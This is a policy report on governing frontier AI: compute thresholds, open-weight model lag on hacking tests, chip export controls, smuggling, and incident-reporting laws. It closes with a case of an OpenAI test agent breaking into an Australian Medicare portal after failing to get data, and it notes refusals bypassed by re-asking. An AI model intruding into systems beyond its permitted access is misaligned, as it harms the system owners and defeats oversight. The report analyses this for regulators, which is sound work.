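A fixed compute threshold stops covering a particular capability once developers can reach it with less compute. Officials could lower the threshold to keep up, but the rule would then cover many more developers, most of them training ordinary models, and inspectors would have more work each year. If the aim is to cover only the handful of leading developers, even leaving the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP would bring in too many companies, because growing budgets and cheaper chips let more of them pass it with models that are no longer exceptional.

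Thresholds based on training compute can already miss capable models, according to data from Epoch AI. Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of R1 that scored the same on Epoch's index but used 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth as much. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not R1. It would also miss DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, which used an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Testing models for capabilities would avoid this problem, but a regulator has to know which models to test, and compute is one of the few things it can estimate before a model exists.

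### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models come from larger companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, but a small company or criminal group that cannot afford to train a model can download one of theirs. The lag between closed and open models therefore indicates how soon these smaller actors can obtain a capability.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimate that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day in that period, they took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the index comes from a sample of test scores, they recalculated it many times with different random samples, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of them. This test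 is generous to open models, and the lag grows to six months if the open model's score has to be strictly higher.

Even six months could underestimate the lag, for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers optimise more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, so the frontier may be further ahead than the models Epoch AI can score.

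Averages across many subjects are a poor guide to particular dangers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked only at hacking in its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compared models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also ran the models through a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The simulated network had no defenders, so these results don't show that either model could break into a well-guarded company.

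| What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|
| General index, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test |
| Short hacking tasks, 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 5 months |
| Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | just under 7 months |
| Hacking tests on open models of January to September 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |

AISI and Epoch AI measure the lag differently. AISI compares release dates, so it measures the lag only when each open model is new, while Epoch AI also counts the days until the next open model is released. The trend is also unclear. AISI found that the lag in hacking capabilities was shrinking, but Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag was slightly longer in 2026 than its average of three months from 2023 to October 2025. The lag has varied a good deal over a longer period. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that an open model took more than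 a year to match GPT-4.

This kind of lag also describes only capabilities that open models have already matched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, while the best closed model at the time scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long open models would take to gain the other nine points. AISI expresses the same reservation about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking skill it had seen. If the recent lag held, open models would reach their level between August and November 2026, but early signs point to a longer wait. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on flaws in the Chrome browser, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide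 margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Open models are cheap to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, at the developers' advertised prices. In a comparison with the older Opus 4.5, V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but this gave little protection because the testers simply asked again.

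### Copying, theft and scattered training

A developer can shorten training by learning from somebody else's model, a method called distillation. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a smaller model to produce similar ones. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the original language model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Distillation undermines compute thresholds in particular, because the usual count excludes the compute used to train the large model that supplied the answers.

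Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, brings trailing developers closer to the frontier at low cost. It doesn't give them a way past the frontier, and their models learn only from the answers the stronger model provides. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results on browser flaws. This is a guess, but it would make sense if the American models refused to write attacks, since Kimi K3 would have had few answers to copy.

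Stealing a model's weights can cut the lag to zero because a stolen model, unlike the published ones, could come straight from the frontier. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief could run it without a data centre, on about thirteen H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as the likely thieves. The developer might not discover the theft for some time.

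The remaining route is to spread training over many sites, so that no single building holds enough chips to attract attention. The obstacle is slow communication between sites. At two bytes per parameter, the updates for a model with 70 billion parameters total 140 gigabytes, which take about 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit internet connection. Chips inside a data centre exchange updates every few seconds. Developers can reduce the delay by compressing what they send, or by letting each site train alone for hours before combining the results, but the sites' copies of the model diverge in the meantime and some of the work is wasted.

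Spreading training across several sites doesn't reduce the number of chips required. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in three months takes more than 3,000 H100s, and an inefficient method takes even more. Decentralised training is therefore more useful to a company or state that has the hardware and wants to avoid detection than to a small group that has neither chips nor money.

### Is there time to prepare?

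Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or careless users. For hacking, the best available estimate of this period is AISI's four to seven months. The US government has revised its chip controls about once a year. At that pace, a government that starts drafting rules only after a dangerous model appears will probably finish after the capability has spread.

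Part of the period may pass before anyone notices a new capability, because a developer that doesn't test a model thoroughly can release it before anyone has discovered everything it can do. But the period can be longer than the lag suggests, since closed developers often have their best models for some time before release. If they told governments and security teams about a new capability at that stage, defenders would gain that time without any delay to the release.

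Software is a favourable case because defenders can use the stronger model first. They can use it to find and repair flaws before a weaker model can find them, and each repair can go out to every user. A large bank could do a lot in five months, but a hospital running old equipment that nobody updates might still be exposed years later.

Keeping new weights private for longer would give the hospital more time, but it would also delay the benefits of open models. AISI itself points out that users can run an open model without sending anyone their data, and that the provider cannot withdraw it. Some customers would value the second benefit highly after the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

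Biological attacks are harder to defend against. Even a very capable model might not find a cure for an agent designed with a weaker one, and a vaccine has to be tested and manufactured before it protects anyone. So defences have to be in place before the capability to design such agents appears. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would hinder attackers whichever model they used and however they obtained it.

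## Can control over chips and computing power limit who builds advanced AI?

Governments have little control over a published method or a downloaded model, but they can stop a company from selling chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, suppliers can refuse to sell, and officials can count the operations. Refusal works only if there are few suppliers, since a buyer with many options will find one willing to sell.

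### Who makes the chips

Engineers design an AI chip with specialised software. A factory then prints the design onto a silicon wafer in dozens of layers. For the finest layers, a lithography machine bounces extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light off a patterned mask and onto the wafer. The finished processor goes into a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor running. Assemblers then build the packages into servers.

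| Step | Main companies | Home states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and design software | Nvidia, AMD, Google; Synopsys, Cadence | United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss | Netherlands, Germany |
| Other machines and chemicals | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, JSR | United States, Japan |
| Manufacture of processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
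| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Supermicro | Taiwan, United States |

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to use older lithography machines that need several passes to print the same detail, which makes production slower and more wasteful.

US law applies to much of this chain. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, a chip made in Taiwan is subject to US export controls if its makers used certain American technology or software, and the controls still apply after a foreign company builds the chip into a server. The other governments in the table also have some control over the chain, which they could use as leverage.

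The effect of export controls depends on which part of the chip supply chain a government restricts. Withholding chips deprives the buyer of only those chips, whereas withholding an EUV machine can deprive a country of several years of chip production. The American controls of December 2024 on high-bandwidth memory have some of both effects. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, they aim to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair its chip industry, since a Chinese factory that can make good processors still needs memory for them.

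### From quotas to deals

The first American controls, in October 2022, targeted China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, extended the licence requirement to more countries, after reports that countries of concern were obtaining restricted chips through third countries.

In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule, would have required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with three tiers of treatment:

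- Eighteen allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could receive chips under a general exemption.
- Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, could expect a refusal.
- Everyone else could expect approval up to a national cap, equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027.

A small buyer in the middle tier could also get about 1,700 chips a year without a licence. Cloud companies from the United States and certain allied countries could apply for a single authorisation to build around the world. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), they would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could have placed no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A company with a million such chips could have placed up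 to 250,000 outside the group, with no more than 70,000 of those in, say, India.

Switzerland, Poland, India and Singapore were all in the middle tier, so the builders of Apertus, the Swiss open model, would have had to share a national quota.

The quotas never took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The older licence requirements for China and most of the Middle East remained, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

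Washington then negotiated with countries one at a time. It signed an AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in the same month. In November 2025 it authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. In return for its agreement, the UAE promised to match its own AI build-up with investment in American data centres and related infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026).

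A July 2026 rule lets UAE government agencies, eight American companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Emirati firms G42 and Core42 import advanced chips into the UAE without a licence. The Emirati firms have approval for only 270 days. To keep it, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for a new assessment, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026).

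### The rule of November 2026

None of this settled whether a Chinese company could rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. The 2023 controls covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China, and the industry took this to exclude rented computing power. ByteDance's use of 36,000 chips in Malaysia depended on that reading. On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim rule that rejects it, and formally rescinded the diffusion rule at the same time. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out who needs a licence:

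- Anyone sending advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month to BIS.
- Anyone sending them to a data centre in any foreign country, if the sender knows that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies from Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A company counts if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's is there.
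- Any foreign data centre that starts to provide this much access with chips it already has. Operators that were doing so before the rule have 90 days to get a licence.
- Anyone exporting certain advanced chips made for a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own designs manufactured abroad.

The arms-embargoed group has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says the rule also covers customers from elsewhere who train or supply models for a user in one of these places. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that ranks videos or products, but not systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software.

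The unit behind the 12 million is total processing performance (TPP), which for an AI chip is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so

TPP ≈ 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that exceeding the threshold takes 758 H100s, or 334 of the newer B200s. Even if ByteDance's 36,000 chips were all H100s, they would total nearly fifty times the threshold.

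Still, in a well-run job, 758 H100s perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, and they could match the training computation of DeepSeek's R1 in five months. A Chinese company can rent slightly fewer than that from a large foreign data centre without triggering the new control. It could do the same at several unconnected data centres, but BIS adds their capacity together if they share workloads, as they would in a single training run. A smaller data centre that rents most of its capacity to one Chinese company falls under the 2023 control instead, as BIS now interprets it.

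The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips were never exported. A Chinese company that loses its computing capacity in Malaysia could therefore try to rent some in Texas.

The rule may also be open to challenge in court. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to its regulations. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it the power to restrict remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

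### How many chips do smugglers move?

Estimates of how many controlled AI chips are smuggled into China have risen steeply. CNAS (2023) expected hundreds that year, or plausibly the low thousands. For 2024, CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) put the number between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the whole period through 2025.

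| Period | Estimate | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | hundreds, plausibly low thousands of chips | researchers' best guess | CNAS |
| 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips; median about 140,000 | open sources and a probabilistic model | CNAS |
| To end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents; median 660,000 | indictments and press investigations, plus an allowance for undetected cases | Epoch AI |

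The smuggling cases that Epoch AI found in indictments and press reports total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Its low estimate is about the same, so it assumes that almost no smuggling went unnoticed. The high estimate is more speculative because it depends on how much smuggling went unnoticed. ChinaTalk puts China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at over 460,000 H100-equivalents. If Epoch AI's median is right, smugglers delivered more computing power than legal foreign suppliers did.

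The estimates probably rose both because smuggling grew and because information improved. Industry sources told Gregory Allen, an export-control analyst, that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the House of Representatives cites journalists who interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks. Each network provided evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million.

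Some smugglers prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China and attaching the copies to other machines, so that the labels would match the manufacturer's records. Smugglers also use shell companies and false shipping papers. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that analysts underestimate evasion because they study these tactics separately, while smugglers combine them.

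BIS, the agency responsible for catching them, has few resources. Its enforcement budget has shrunk in real terms, according to CNAS (2025), even though its work grew after Russia invaded Ukraine and the US introduced the chip controls in 2022.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. By November 2025 its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Bloomberg called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

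American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether the Singapore company Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* describes a New York Times investigation, which alleged that Megaspeed either sent chips to China or let Chinese companies use them remotely. Sending them to China without a licence would have been illegal. Renting them out remotely was widely thought to be legal until November 2026, so investigators need to know which happened, if either did. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

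In May 2025 Commerce Department officials asked Nvidia for Megaspeed's sales records, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later, according to Raj's *Explained*. The department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, a register of companies that need a licence to receive American goods and will probably be refused one, until 23 November 2026. It also listed six related companies, including Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Apex had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as collateral. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

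In February 2025, Singapore opened its own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases. Its police and prosecutors found insufficient evidence that a former chief executive had committed this offence, and cited the limited information they had received from the United States and other jurisdictions. They are still investigating the company and six other people. The case shows how hard it is to prove diversion when the sales records, the buyer and the servers are in three different countries.

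### Who reports what to whom?

The November rule requires know-your-customer checks along the supply chain. A data centre has to find out who its customers are and whether anyone from an arms-embargoed country owns or controls them. It gives evidence of these checks to the company selling it chips, which must be able to show that evidence to BIS. If the data centre declines to answer or can't, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

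These checks depend on accurate ownership records. A Straits Times reporter who visited the registered address of Megaspeed's parent company found an interior design firm there. A customer can also divide its work among several providers, so that none of them sees all of it. Ansari describes a proposal for each provider to count the chip-hours a customer uses and issue a warning at a set fraction of a regulatory threshold. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. If the warning came at a tenth of that, or 700,000 hours, a customer who split the work evenly among twenty providers would use 350,000 hours at each and trigger no warning. Providers would have to pool their records to detect this, and many would be reluctant to reveal their customers to competitors or foreign governments.

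Location verification addresses the other route, in which the chips themselves move. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies after t seconds is at most

d = 200,000 × t / 2

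kilometres away. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the server is in nearby Singapore. A reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, a reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can slow a reply down but can't make it travel faster, and copying the label on a server doesn't copy the key.

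The operator of the server could report suspicious replies to the exporter or to BIS. But a slow reply may only mean a congested network, and a chip that stops replying could be broken, disconnected or stolen. The method also can't detect remote access, because a chip in Johor passes the test even if its user is in Beijing. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, proposed requiring location verification. Buyers may object to hardware that reports to a foreign government. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shut-off features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. Buyers would object more strongly to chips that also verified what their owners were computing.

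CSIS proposes tracking shipments instead, with only certified distributors handling the first sale of a chip and approved carriers reporting its movements to BIS. This would make false shipping papers harder to use, but it wouldn't help much if the buyer accepted the chips at the declared destination and moved the servers a year later.

A suppliers' group would coordinate the governments that host the chip supply chain. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 that it had made using a reactor Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. Its members agree on a list of sensitive goods and the conditions for selling them, then license exports under their own laws. They tell one another when they refuse a sale, so that a competitor in another country doesn't take the order.

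A chip version could start with just the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. If Japan blocked a sale of machines to a suspected front company, the Dutch government would learn of it before ASML shipped anything. Members could also share sales records with countries such as Singapore, whose investigators lacked them. But most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so its membership would need an unusual legal form. China would be outside the group and free to sell to anyone the members refused.

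A chip group might also make exceptions for favoured customers. The nuclear group decides by consensus, yet in 2008 it exempted India from one of its main conditions after the United States lobbied for it. The United States might hesitate to join a chip group, since it can already impose many of its rules on foreign companies and would have to give the other members a say. But those members would have more reason to enforce rules they had helped to write.

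### The case against controls

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, warned that the diffusion rule's quotas would push other countries towards rival suppliers of AI infrastructure (SIA, 2025). The association has a commercial interest, but recent events in China lend its warning some support. Since January 2026 the United States has reviewed licence applications to export H200-class chips to China case by case, but few orders have come. Mint reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed this to China's efforts to develop competing chips.

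China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls are at most part of the reason it is doing so. Its factories also cannot meet demand yet, going by figures from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that campaigns for the controls. It says Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while annual Chinese demand for Nvidia's H20 alone was an estimated 1.8 million. The objection that controls push China to make its own chips is weaker against controls on lithography machines and memory, because although these also give China a reason to build its own, they make it harder to do so.

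If China succeeds, the other controls will become much less effective. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, other countries might be able to buy advanced chips that American rules don't cover.

A second objection is that the controls burden countries that have done little to deserve it. Under the November rule, a Brazilian university generally needs a licence for even a small order of advanced chips, while Amazon can equip a data centre in São Paulo without one if its supplier files the reports. The withdrawn diffusion rule would have let the university buy about 1,700 chips a year without a licence. BIS could restore such an exemption for Brazil and the four Asian countries, but smugglers might then split a large order among many small buyers.

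BIS can defend the preference for American companies on security grounds, because American companies are easier to inspect and prosecute. But the preference also gives them an advantage over local competitors, and Emirati firms can keep their approval by becoming American. President Trump said in December 2025 that the government would take 25% of the revenue from H200 sales to China, which is hard to explain as a security measure. Diplomacy also affects enforcement. Reuters reported in June 2026 that Washington had held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. A government asked to turn away Chinese customers might reasonably wonder whether Washington will drop the rule in the next trade negotiation.

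The US has threatened governments that don't cooperate. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department may respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations when countries tolerate evasion. It also reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, which could help with the discrepancies in its trade statistics.

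Chip controls do least to limit the use of models that are already public. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that even the diffusion rule's control on model weights covered only closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The November rule removes that control. But anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it. Each copy of a trillion-parameter model takes about thirteen H100s, which is all a criminal group would need to run a single copy. Running 10,000 copies takes about 130,000 chips, which a country under controls would struggle to obtain.

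## How can governments regulate firms that compete across borders?

To influence how a developer tests, guards and releases its models, a government has to regulate the developer itself, because chip controls can't make a company careful once it has its chips. That is hard for most governments, since nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese and keep their staff, records and most of their data centres in their home countries.

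### What can a regulator learn, and what can it stop?

Governments have six main instruments.

| Instrument | What the regulator learns | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | What the developer says about its models, risks and precautions | False or missing statements |
| Licensing | Whatever an applicant must submit before training or release | The training run or the release |
| Mandatory testing | How a model performs on chosen tests | A release, if the law makes it depend on the results |
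| Independent audit | Whether the developer follows its own procedures | Nothing directly, but the findings can justify an order |
| Incident reporting | What has already gone wrong | Further harm, if the report comes early enough |
| Liability | What comes out in court, often years later | Nothing in advance, though the prospect of paying damages may deter |

Disclosure rules require the least work from the state, because developers do most of it. But a developer can honestly describe a weak safety plan and carry on, unless another rule forbids it.

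Licensing gives the state the most power, but the EU, California and New York do not license frontier models. China comes closer by requiring companies to undergo a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion. An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended licences for large data centres, but the standards would cover power, water and location.

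Testers first need access to the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK's AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but has no legal power to demand access and relies on developers' goodwill.

An auditor can notice things that a test of the finished model would miss, such as engineers overriding a safety check. But the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, who therefore has a reason to be lenient. Two California bills of 2025 were meant to address this problem. AB 1405, as introduced, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and bar them from auditing companies they have a financial interest in. SB 813, as introduced, would let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify models, and would give the developers of certified models a defence against some injury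 lawsuits. This defence would give developers a strong incentive to seek certification, but they might look for the most lenient certifier. Neither bill passed in 2025.

Liability works best for harms that are modest and easy to trace. A company with $1 billion in assets that causes $10 billion of damage can pay only a tenth of it, so its owners have little reason to worry about the rest. Victims must also show which company's model harmed them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this easier for software sold after 9 December 2026, because courts can order companies to hand over evidence. The directive compensates only individuals, so a hacked government agency would need another basis for a claim.

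### The laws as they stand

The EU's AI Act and two American state laws contain the most detailed duties for frontier developers outside China.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties cover | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and others the Commission designates | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
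| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
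| Can the regulator withdraw a model? | Yes | No | No |

The EU's power to designate models partly makes up for the weakness of compute thresholds. DeepSeek's V4-Pro falls just short of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Commission could still apply the strictest duties to it based on its capabilities.

California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's law has a similar design. Illinois is pursuing its own measure, SB 315, so developers could face different deadlines in different states. These laws may also change or disappear, because President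 Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, and it allows a fine of €600 million at a turnover of €20 billion. By comparison, the maximum fine in California is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. Even if fines don't deter companies, the Commission has other powers. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrective steps (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), and it can restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

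In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to the developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office called each a "simple request", but a misleading answer can lead to a fine and an inadequate one to an evaluation of the model.

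The office also has sources inside the industry. Engineers and contractors can send it anonymous reports, and a company that builds on another developer's model can complain if that developer breaks the rules, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). These sources matter because the hardest duties rely on developers' own reports. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) makes this complaint and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results.

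None of these laws seems to have led to a penalty by the start of December 2026. The Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent incidents, but Uuk mentions no fine or order to withdraw a model. California's attorney general does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53, and New York's law was not yet in force.

### An American agent in an Australian portal

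Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI was testing an AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks by itself. The agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal that Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

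Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It then waited 29 days before writing to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia noticed the email a day and a half later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

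A reporting deadline would have removed part of this delay. Under a 72-hour rule like New York's, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days before it did. But the 72 hours start when the developer discovers the incident, so the rule would not have shortened the first 54 days of the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed the breach might never have become known without the company's email. OpenAI was then using about 7,000 processors and spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for similar cases. A company that didn't search would have had nothing to report, so a reporting rule also needs to require companies to look for incidents.

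American state law would have been little help to Australia. The incidents that developers must report under California's SB 53 mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the reports go to state officials. In Australia, the company could decide whether to give notice, as both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament.

Australia's existing powers over a company in San Francisco were also weak. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear at a parliamentary committee hearing on 6 October and sent Kwon, who apologised.

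Criminal law did not settle the matter either. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but the police said only that they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that Australia prohibits computer intrusion. But the usual intrusion offence requires a person who meant to gain access and knew that it was unauthorised, and OpenAI says it did not intend this. The government is therefore considering a new offence of failing to prevent such conduct by an AI model.

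On 10 November the Australian government announced a broader plan. Frontier developers that want to operate in the country would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, give independent evaluators access, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. A new regulator would impose penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the plan did not specify which companies it would cover, how fast they must report or how large the penalties would be. The government intends to introduce a bill in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

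According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the parliamentary committee's final report proposes giving evaluators much the same access to a developer's systems as employees have, and letting companies that train models abroad meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. An Australian regulator could then learn what goes on in a Californian data centre without sending inspectors, if the local institute cooperated. The committee also wants to stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of what it was required to report, although they could still investigate independently. This would make honest reporting less risky for companies, but a company might receive only a light penalty for a serious failure if no other evidence existed.

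The plan covers only companies that want to operate in Australia, but the agent needed just an internet connection to cause the breach. A developer with no Australian customers could cause the same breach and lose nothing by ignoring the regulator. Better drafting can't close this gap, so Australia would need help from the developer's home government.

### Britain's access to American models

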